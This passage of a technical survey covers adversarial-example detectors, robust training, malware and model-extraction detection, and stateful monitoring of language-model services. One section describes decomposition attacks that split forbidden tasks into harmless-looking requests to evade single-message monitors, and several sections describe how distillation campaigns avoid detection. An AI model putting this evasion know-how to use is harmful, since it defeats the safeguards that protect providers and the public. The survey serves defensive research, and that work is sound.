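Neither the image-feature nor the activity-graph study included a boundary-following attack. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack finish close to the decision boundary and keep shrinking the change to the image, as DeepFool and C&W do. Square changes almost every pixel by the full amount allowed, as FGSM does. A study whose only query-based attack is Square may therefore have tested one of the easier ones to detect.

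### Why learned detectors fail

A detector trained on one attack can use any difference between the images that attack produces and clean images. Many of these differences come from how the attack's optimiser works and are not needed to fool the classifier.

Detectors tend to do worse on smaller perturbations. Long and colleagues found that the LID and Mahalanobis detectors became notably worse at recognising C&W when the attack ran for more steps, which it uses to look for smaller changes. Yang and colleagues tested images altered to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules. Their detector was right 86.82% of the time when the perturbation was limited to 16/255 and 98.20% when it had no limit. *Noise Sensitivity* reports that detectors usually generalise to stronger versions of the attack they trained on but not to weaker ones, which suggests training on faint or unusual attacks.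 *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports this, since training on Square, FAB and another complex attack usually transferred better to FGSM and PGD than training on FGSM and PGD transferred to the complex attacks.

Another by-product of an attack is how far it pushes an image past the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a detector measures only how strongly the classifier supports its chosen label, and clean images score between 4 and 6. Images from attack A, which stops just past the boundary, score between 1 and 3, while those from attack B, which continues far beyond it, score between 7 and 9.

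| Detector | Rule | Attack A caught | Attack B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | Flag below 3.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on B | Flag above 6.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on clean data | Flag outside 3.5 to 6.5 | 100% | 100% |

The detector trained on A scores every picture produced by B as less suspicious than every clean picture, so its AUC on B is 0%, which is worse than chance. Adding examples of B to the training data helps only if the detector can learn two thresholds, which a logistic regression on this single feature cannot do.

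KD-BU's AUC of 2.73% on PGD looks like a real case of this. Reversing its ranking would give 97.27%, almost as good as the 97.89% it reached after training on PGD. The features did separate PGD pictures from clean ones, but training on FGSM made the detector rank them in the wrong order. This is probably because PGD's many steps move a picture deep into the wrong class, where it resembles typical members of that class, while FGSM's single large step more often leaves it in a sparse area.

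Granese and colleagues produced a milder version of the effect with 600 artificial points in two classes. An attack that maximised the classifier's error moved points well into the wrong class, while one that maximised its uncertainty moved them towards the boundary. A detector trained on the first attack fell from 71% accuracy to 62% when tested on the second, and one trained on the second fell from 87% to 63% when tested on the first. A detector trained on both scored 66.3% on the first attack and 79.8% on the second. On each attack, this was worse than the detector trained on that attack alone but better than the one trained only on the other. In their tests on CIFAR-10, LID detected the uncertainty-based attacks more easily than some of the others, while feature squeezing did especially badly on them.

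### Detectors trained only on clean data

A detector trained only on clean data cannot learn an attack's by-products. In the example above, the clean-data detector catches both attacks because it flags anything unusual. It would still miss an attack whose results scored 5 and would flag unusual but harmless pictures.

Detectors trained on one attack have not clearly done better than detectors trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the distance-based groups in MEAD, the two clean-data detectors had AUCs of 66.4% and 64.6%, while the three trained on PGD had AUCs of 71.8%, 64.0% and 53.0%.

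One reason is that many clean-data detectors look for anomalies on only one side. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors normally used to recognise unfamiliar kinds of picture. The table gives five of their AUCs for an ImageNet classifier under white-box attack.

| What the detector measures | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
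|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, based on the strength of the raw outputs | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| Highest class probability | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Distance to the nearest training pictures | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

The energy detector treats strong outputs as a sign of a normal picture. PGD makes the outputs so strong that nearly all its results score as more normal than clean photographs, as attack B's did in the example. Flagging unusually strong outputs as well as weak ones would catch PGD but add false alarms, and an attacker who knew the rule could stop the attack before the outputs became that strong. The Mahalanobis detector shows the opposite pattern, with almost perfect detection of PGD and near-chance detection of FGSM and DeepFool.

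Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trains several student networks to imitate a fixed teacher network on clean pictures. The detector flags a picture when the students' outputs differ too much from the teacher's, which should happen on adversarial pictures because the students were trained only on clean ones. The detector outperformed the alternatives on two of four image datasets and did about as well against large changes on the other two. When the attacker also knew the detector and optimised against it, the detector remained robust on two datasets, but every detector failed on the other two.

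## Query monitoring for text, malware and language-model services

Image attackers send near-duplicates mostly because small steps work well. Someone trying to get past a spam or malware filter also improves one input by trial and error, although the steps look different from those in image attacks. But someone copying a model, or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, needs answers to many questions that don't have to resemble one another.

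### Text

Attackers usually change words in a text, since it has no pixel values to adjust slightly. A typical word-substitution attack first deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the classifier's output most, then replaces those with synonyms until the label changes. For a 20-word film review, the first stage takes 20 queries, and any two of them share at least 18 words. If the attacker then tries five synonyms for each of four words, the second stage adds up to 20 queries, and any two of those share at least 16 words. The assumption that an attack's queries are near-duplicates therefore fits this kind of attack well.

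*Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* presents Stateful Query Analysis, which searches the query history for suspiciously similar sequences before the attacker finishes an adversarial example. In tests against several black-box attacks, it detected over 99.9% of the attack sequences, a figure closer to an attack detection rate than to detection coverage. The figure doesn't show how many honest users the detector would flag, since a detector that flagged every sequence would score 100%. Harmless near-duplicates are common in text because people recheck a letter after each edit and companies send thousands of messages from one template.

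### Malware

Many malware classifiers describe a program as a list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the program has a certain feature, such as a call to a particular system function or a network address it contacts. An attacker can't change these values by small fractions, and the altered program must still work as malware. Attackers therefore often copy features from harmless programs into the malware. The usual measure of distance between two programs is the number of features in which they differ, written L0.

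An attacker can easily inflate this distance by adding code that never runs. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) therefore also counts the features that two programs share. Suppose ordinary programs differ in 60 features on average and share 20. If a new query differs from an earlier one in only 3 features, its distance score is (60 − 3)/60 = 0.95. Adding 50 unused features raises the distance to 53 and cuts the score to 0.12. But if the malware needs 35 features to work, both versions still have them, so the sharing score is at least (35 − 20)/20 = 0.75.

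MalProtect also checks whether a query has unusually many features and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input, but does so poorly when the input is unlike its training data. A small decision model combines the scores. If it detects an attack, the service returns "malware", so the attacker can't tell whether the attack was detected or the query failed to evade the classifier.

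Rashid and Such compared MalProtect with a detector that uses only L0 distance, Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector, and *PRADA*, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed to detect model copying. The table gives the average share of malware samples that evaded six classifiers. The attacker knew the classifiers' training data but not that a detector was in place.

| Detector | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | DREBIN (Android) |
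|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest average) | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| L0 distance only | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62.0% |
| 2019 detector | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect (best version) | 13% | 5% | 6% |

MalProtect detected these attacks after about six queries on the first two datasets and two on the third. Its false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone, while PRADA's was high on nearly every dataset. An attacker who knew how MalProtect worked did no better on the two Android datasets, the only ones where this test was possible.

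The comparison favours MalProtect because Rashid and Such trained its decision model partly on simulated attacks, which were probably similar to those in the test, and ran the 2019 detector without its image encoder. They also altered lists of features instead of real programs. Still, the weak results for L0 distance suggest that similarity alone is a poor signal for malware. MalProtect's decisions also depended more on the autoencoder's reconstruction error than on the similarity scores.

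### Copying an image classifier

In model copying, also called model extraction, someone trains a substitute model on a service's answers. Some attackers do this to prepare transfer attacks, while others may want to avoid paying for the original. In either case, the queries need not cluster around one image.

PRADA examines how one client's queries are spaced:

1. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest of a selected set of earlier ones that received the same label.
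2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a value W of at most 1. The closer the distances are to a bell curve, the higher W is.
4. It flags the client if W falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary queries to follow roughly a bell curve, as distances between random points do. Synthetic pictures used to copy a model give a different distribution. In one earlier attack, the copier starts with a few real pictures and makes new ones by raising or lowering every value by 0.1. An MNIST picture has 784 values, so each new picture lies up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the one it came from, and many distances fall near the same value. PRADA checks for this regularity, much as GWAD checks for regular angles, and does not need near-duplicate queries.

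On MNIST, PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries, of which the first 100 were real pictures, and raised no false alarms. It did less well on traffic signs, where one of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks took larger steps and produced distances that happened to match those between real signs. PRADA missed the traffic-sign attack at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90. At 0.94 it detected the attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on the pictures a car takes as it approaches a sign.

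#### Copying with natural images

In the Knockoff nets attack, the copier sends ordinary photographs from another collection instead of synthetic images. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) used the attack to copy five image classifiers, and the copies were 53.5% to 94.8% accurate. According to the paper, no detector at the time was designed specifically to catch copying with natural data. *D-ADD* (2025) compares the distances between honest queries with those between Knockoff queries, and on that basis describes PRADA as unsuitable against Knockoff nets. The Knockoff queries were clothing pictures for copying a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier.

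PRADA fails here because the copier doesn't generate one picture from another, so the distances between pictures lack the regularity that PRADA relies on. Knockoff nets can also be more effective than the kind of attack PRADA detects. In *HODA* (2021), which gave each attack 50,000 queries, Knockoff nets produced significantly better copies than two attacks that use synthetic pictures.

Later detectors use other signals. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposes checking whether queries come from a different distribution than the model's usual inputs, and *HODA* uses how hard the queries are to classify. An attacker who copies a model using photographs similar to those of ordinary customers would probably produce little of either signal.

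### Adversarial reprogramming

In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker makes someone else's model do a different job. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used ImageNet classifiers to diagnose skin lesions and eye disease. The attacker has "goldfish", "white shark" and four other labels, for example, stand for one type of lesion. The attacker places each medical picture in the middle of a larger one and searches for a single coloured frame that makes the classifier give the right labels for all the pictures.

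A black-box attacker finds the frame by estimating gradients, which involves sending each picture with many slightly different frames. These queries are near-duplicates, so Zheng and colleagues tested the 2019 detector on them. The detector can raise at most one flag per 51 queries. In a skin-lesion attack of 51,480 queries, it raised 980 flags, or 97% of the maximum. Across all the direct attacks, it raised between 83% and 97% of the maximum.

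The attacker can use fewer queries by first preparing the frame on a substitute model. In the skin-lesion test, this cut the attack to 4,680 queries and 78 flags, while the reprogrammed model's accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 78.7%. If each flag closes an account, the attacker loses 78 accounts instead of 980. The detector still raised 85% of the maximum number of flags possible for that many queries, almost the same share as before, so this percentage does not reflect the drop in lost accounts.

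These numbers are also consistent with 780 pictures sent six times each. If so, the detector must have treated different skin pictures in similar frames as near-duplicates, because it averages over the 50 nearest earlier queries and at most five of those could show the same picture. Zheng and colleagues set its threshold on varied ImageNet photographs, so a clinic that uploads skin pictures with identical borders might also trigger it. They did not test an adaptive attacker.

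### What a monitor of single messages misses

Operators of language models also face decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests and combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Asking for a cover letter or help with an interview question is normal, and only the combination of requests reveals the fraud.

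*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a better classifier of single messages cannot solve this problem, because honest users send the same requests. Blocking a request may harm an honest user, and allowing it may give an attacker part of what they need. A similarity detector doesn't help much either, because an attacker's requests, such as those for a cover letter and an interview answer, can share a purpose but few words.

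Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure the problem. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong models could answer, well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. GPT-5, since superseded, answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions are multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of that score.

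They then tested whether a monitor could distinguish parts of these questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

#### Linking one user's requests

Brown and colleagues' stateful defence gives every message a suspicion score and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring messages, however old they are. A language model then reads these together and judges the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can connect the messages.

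Keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless requests soon replace harmful ones in a list of the latest. But the monitor still has to pick out the harmful messages individually. Suppose it keeps 30 messages, and a user sends 10 parts of a harmful task among 390 harmless requests. With an AUC of 0.76, on average 24% of the harmless requests, or about 94, would score higher than a given harmful one, so many of the 10 parts would not be kept. In Brown and colleagues' tests, mixing in harmless requests still raised false positives considerably for every classifier.

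This defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account. If the provider has to guess which accounts belong together, it may separate one attacker's requests or combine those of unrelated customers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, every practical defence tested did worse than an ideal one that makes the best use of everything the service can observe.

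### Detecting coordinated copying of language models

Developers can train a cheaper language model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. Many companies do this with their own models, but a competitor may do it without permission and spread the queries over many accounts. The queries can be natural and varied, as with Knockoff nets.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) first tried PRADA's original method on text. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, so it did slightly worse than chance.

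Their own detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with past harmless traffic. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 S(new, past),

where S is the average similarity between queries from the two groups named. If the average is 0.5 within each group but 0.4 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. If all three averages are equal, it is 0. No query has to resemble any other closely, as long as the mix of topics changes.

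The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window in which at least 25% of the queries came from a copier. It flagged 93.7% of windows when the copier's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. The detector needs many queries per window. In a test on five of the 14 pairs of copying and harmless queries, it flagged 74.4% of windows with a 5% share at the usual window size, but only 1.2% when windows held 100 queries.

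#### A test on real conversations

Most of Liu and colleagues' harmless queries came from fixed datasets, such as film reviews, whereas real customers' interests change from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested detectors on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, after adding 50 simulated accounts that were trying to copy a model. The MMD detector raised false alarms in 11.6% of harmless cases, although Khilar had set it to a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 60% of campaigns that used a dataset of maths questions, while detectors that judged each account alone caught at most 1%.

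Khilar's most robust detector detects accounts whose topics all differ from normal traffic in the same direction, whatever the size of the difference. If someone copying the model mixes ordinary requests into every account, the differences shrink but their direction stays the same. Khilar fixed the detector's settings and then ran it once on data from 17 later weeks.

| Traffic added to the week | Cases flagged |
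|---|---|
| Copying with maths questions | 100% |
| The same, half of it ordinary requests | 57% |
| Real users' requests, chosen to be hard to detect | 4% |
| Honest testing of the model from 10 accounts | 100% |
| Honest testing of the model from 3 accounts | 34% |
| None | 1.9% |

The detector therefore recognises groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whether or not they are copying the model. Khilar also gives a limit for every query-based detector. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of honest users sends queries that look exactly like those of a copying campaign. If the detector may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch at most α/π of such campaigns. With α = 1% and π = 10%, it can catch at most 10% of them.

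Campaigns that avoided detection were less effective in these tests. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. After 3,000 queries, the model's score on a maths test had risen by 10.4 percentage points with the easily detected campaign and by at most 4.4 with any campaign that escaped every detector. The comparison used only one small model and one test.

The copying accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable at shares of 2.5% or less, and 50 copying accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. When a campaign was already under way and growing slowly while the provider collected its reference data, detection by the most robust method fell from 98% to 32%. Liu and colleagues found that their detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows when copying queries made up 5% of the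 reference data.

### What companies and governments report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. One example prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic describes variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

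In that case near-duplicates were still useful evidence, provided that Anthropic compared accounts. But it also used shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other account data, which Khilar's tests deliberately exclude. Anthropic's figures show that large campaigns happen, but it gives no detection or false positive rates for its classifiers or its tools for finding coordinated accounts, and nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

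Khilar takes two cases from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the largest campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made over 151 million exchanges in three months, and Anthropic linked the accounts by the fixed prompt they all used. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributes its largest case to operators connected with Alibaba. In the other campaign, 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days, or about six per account per day. A similarity detector with a shared query store might catch the first campaign but would find little to match in the second. If the forwarded requests are statistically the same as other customers' requests, Khilar's limit applies.

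The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns in September 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberInsider reports that the agencies advise providers to look for business-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and automated activity around the clock. These signs do not depend on what the queries contain, so varying the wording would not hide them. But a legitimate customer who runs automated software day and night would also show some of them.

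## Defences against one attack family and defences against many

A special-purpose defence relies on how an attack searches. A similarity detector works only if the attacker sends near-duplicates, and GWAD works only if the angles between successive changes to the image follow a regular pattern. A general defence limits what any attack within a perturbation budget can achieve. For example, a classifier that labels every image within the budget correctly withstands these attacks whether the attacker estimates gradients, follows the decision boundary or uses a substitute model.

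Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are the best-known general defences. Only smoothing comes with a proof.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, w, to reduce its average error on clean pictures. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst altered version of each picture:

min over w of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ].

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, δ is the change to the picture, and E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the classifier to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible (the outer minimum). Suppose the loss is 0.1 on a clean picture of a dog but 2.3 on the worst version within the budget. Adversarial training adjusts the classifier to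 reduce the 2.3, whereas ordinary training would gain little from this picture because the loss on the clean version is already low.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so designers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD. The defence is general only if that attack comes close to the true maximum. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained on a weaker, one-step attack. Such training can make a network robust, but it can also make the loss curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient points in a useless direction, as happened here. One-step examples computed from the network's own parameters gave it an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on a different network gave it 36.3%, so an attacker did better without access to the parameters.

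Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data that were made on several other networks with fixed parameters. The network in training cannot weaken these examples, because they don't depend on its parameters. They also prove a limit on the error that future black-box attacks can cause, but only for attacks not much stronger on average than those used in training. The method therefore protects mainly against transfer attacks.

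### How robust current models are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark. The last column shows how much less accurate all the robust models for that benchmark were on clean pictures, on average, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

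| Benchmark and budget | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

An attacker with full access to the best CIFAR-10 model can therefore fool it on about a fifth of the pictures it normally gets right (18.3 of 93.6 percentage points). The losses in the last column are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. The best ordinary classifiers of any design reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

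Black-box attacks succeed much less often than AutoAttack, a set of attacks that mostly use the model's parameters. Djilani and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows success rates against two adversarially trained classifiers, a ResNet-50 from 2020 and the newer, much larger Swin-L. TREMBA, like BASES, combines substitute models with queries.

| Attack | Search | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
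|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Mostly white-box | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square | Random search | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| Sign-Flip | Label-only queries | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| LGV | Transfer | 2.92% | 1.03% |

Against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded 89.56% of the time and BASES 81.08%. So one defence weakened attacks from several families, although its designers had not trained it on any of them.

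### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the service adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the returned label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

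Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "dog" and 10% as "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because a change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the cloud moves directly away from the region that the network labels "dog". A shift of length d then lowers the share of copies labelled "dog" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. A shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, so "cat" can have an equal share.

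The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it requires a lot of computation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the operator classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, calculates a cautious lower estimate of p_A, and issues no certificate if that estimate is 50% or less. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the operator can only conclude that p_A is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

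The guarantee is also specific to Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 55.4 times that amount. A radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an L∞ budget of 0.0116, or about 3/255. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius guarantees less than half of 1/255. The 2019 paper proves that this kind of noise cannot certify any region that extends beyond the Euclidean one, unless the operator knows more about the classifier than its label probabilities. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes.

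### Several distances and unforeseen attacks

A general defence covers every search method, but only for perturbations within a set budget under one distance measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the distance measure and the budget as part of any robustness claim.

Two simple classifiers show how much robustness can depend on the distance measure. Classifier A adds up all 3,072 values of a picture, and classifier B multiplies a single value by 55.4. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 can move either score by at most 27.7, so they are equally robust by that measure. But changing each value by up to 0.03 (an L∞ change of 0.03) can move A's score by 92 and B's by only 1.7.

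Real networks show the same problem in a milder form. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ leaderboard under several distances and reported an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. This presumably means their accuracy fell that much further under the least favourable distance.

Designers can train on several distances at once, but this lowers robustness to each. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for doing this on CIFAR-10. They used L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, as well as L∞ and L2 (Euclidean) distance. The union column gives the share of pictures the classifier gets right under all three kinds of attack.

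| Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Best of the four | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Highest clean accuracy | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Highest union accuracy | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

At the larger budgets, the method with the best union accuracy misclassified a quarter of clean pictures, and for more than 60% of pictures at least one attack succeeded. When Jin and colleagues trained a similar small network against L∞ changes alone, it scored 83.65% on clean pictures and 48.3% under L∞ attack. Covering the other two distances therefore lowered clean accuracy by about nine points and L∞ robustness by about five, though the training methods also differed in other ways.

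Some changes fall outside all of these budgets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that adding a small bounded change to each picture cannot represent many of the variations in real images. A person barely notices when a picture moves sideways by one pixel, but the Euclidean distance between the two versions can be huge, as it was for the black and white stripes. Larger versions of familiar changes can also weaken a defence. When Djilani and colleagues raised the L∞ budget from 4/255 to 16/255 and gave the query attacks twice as many queries, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost part of its advantage over the ordinary one.

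High robustness on one test does not guarantee high robustness on another, even with the same budget. Djilani and colleagues tested a model that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with plain adversarial training. These attacks used ordinary networks as substitutes, which probably made the ordinary network in the mixture easy to fool.

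Attackers can also use published robust models as substitutes. This raised the success rate of BASES against Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, a transfer attack, from 0.53% to 8.16%. The same substitutes worked less well than ordinary ones against an ordinary target, so an attacker has to guess which kind of model the service uses.

### What Tramèr's theorem covers

Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones. Keeping an ordinary classifier and rejecting altered pictures is no easier than building a robust classifier if the detector judges each picture alone. Tramèr proved that such a detector, if robust at ε, implies a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that is robust at ε/2. This classifier makes no more errors on clean pictures than the detector does, counting wrongly rejected pictures as errors.

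Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to ten errors in a message, any two valid messages must differ in more than ten places. A message with five errors is therefore closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can correct it. Likewise, a classifier that can detect adversarial perturbations up to a given size can correct those up to half that size.

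Tramèr checked several published results, including a 2019 detector with a reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier known to Tramèr reached 30%. Methods with proofs of robustness fit the theorem much better. A certified detector reached 37% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that budget.

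Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. If AutoAttack's figures are taken as exact, the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison would give a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. But this detector would also reject at least 18% of clean pictures. These are pictures that the model labels correctly but whose labels an attacker could change within 8/255. Operators usually want a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.

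Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computing time also apply to these detectors. Tramèr gives the example of the trade-off between robustness to different kinds of input change. The option to reject inputs therefore does not remove the difficulty of defending against changes measured by several distances at once.

#### Why query sequences are different

The theorem assumes that earlier queries do not affect the detector's answers. But the slow classifier labels a rejected picture by searching nearby for one that the detector accepts, and this search sends the detector a long series of near-duplicates. A similarity detector would start to reject them, probably including the clean original, so the construction would fail.

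Freezing the detector's query store before the search begins would make the detector a fixed function, so the theorem would apply to it. With an empty store, however, the frozen detector accepts everything, so it is as easy to fool as the classifier behind it. If the store already holds a near-copy of the picture, the detector rejects the clean picture too. Neither version is robust in Tramèr's sense, so the theorem doesn't imply a surprisingly robust classifier in either case.

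The theorem therefore leaves open whether good detection from query sequences is possible. It still applies to any part of a defence that has to judge a first query on its own, as with a transfer attack.

### Ensemble training with a stateful detector

Combining defences does not automatically help. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one against white-box attacks. A combination is more promising if each defence covers attacks that the others cannot.

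Chen and colleagues tested such a combination in their 2019 paper. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ensemble adversarial training to resist transfer attacks, and put their similarity detector in front of it to catch query attacks. The table shows what each part contributes at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Against transfer attacks, the detector alone gives the same results as no defence, because it cannot recognise a finished adversarial image.

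| Defence | Error on clean pictures | Transfer, FGSM | Transfer, targeted C&W | Flags per successful Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 73.8% | 18.8% | none |
| Detector only | 7.8% | 73.8% | 18.8% | 288 |
| Ensemble training only | 14.6% | 14.4% | 1.0% | none |
| Both | 14.6% | 14.4% | 1.0% | 391 |

The trained classifier made about as many errors on FGSM's pictures as on clean ones, so this attack may have achieved almost nothing.

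Ensemble training also helped against query attacks by making them succeed less often or need more queries, but it did not stop them. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of pictures, but it needed about 19,900 queries on average instead of 14,700. Each extra query gave the detector another chance to flag the attack, so the number of flags rose by about a third. The best version of NES succeeded on only 17% of pictures and set off 442 flags on average.

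Chen and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack that exploits the gap between the two defences. The attacker sends 8,192 noisy versions of one picture, different enough from one another to set off few flags. The attacker then uses the answers to train a substitute that imitates the classifier around that picture, and builds the adversarial example on the substitute. This succeeded 14% of the time against the detector with an ordinary classifier and 5% with the trained one, setting off 82 flags in both cases. It needs the fewest accounts of these attacks, but works only if the attacker will accept any wrong label.

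Most of the harm from these defences falls on honest customers. In a million harmless queries, the trained classifier would make about 68,000 more mistakes than the ordinary one, while the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms. The two numbers don't measure the same harm, however, because a false alarm can lead to a customer's account being closed.

### Random cropping with a stateful detector

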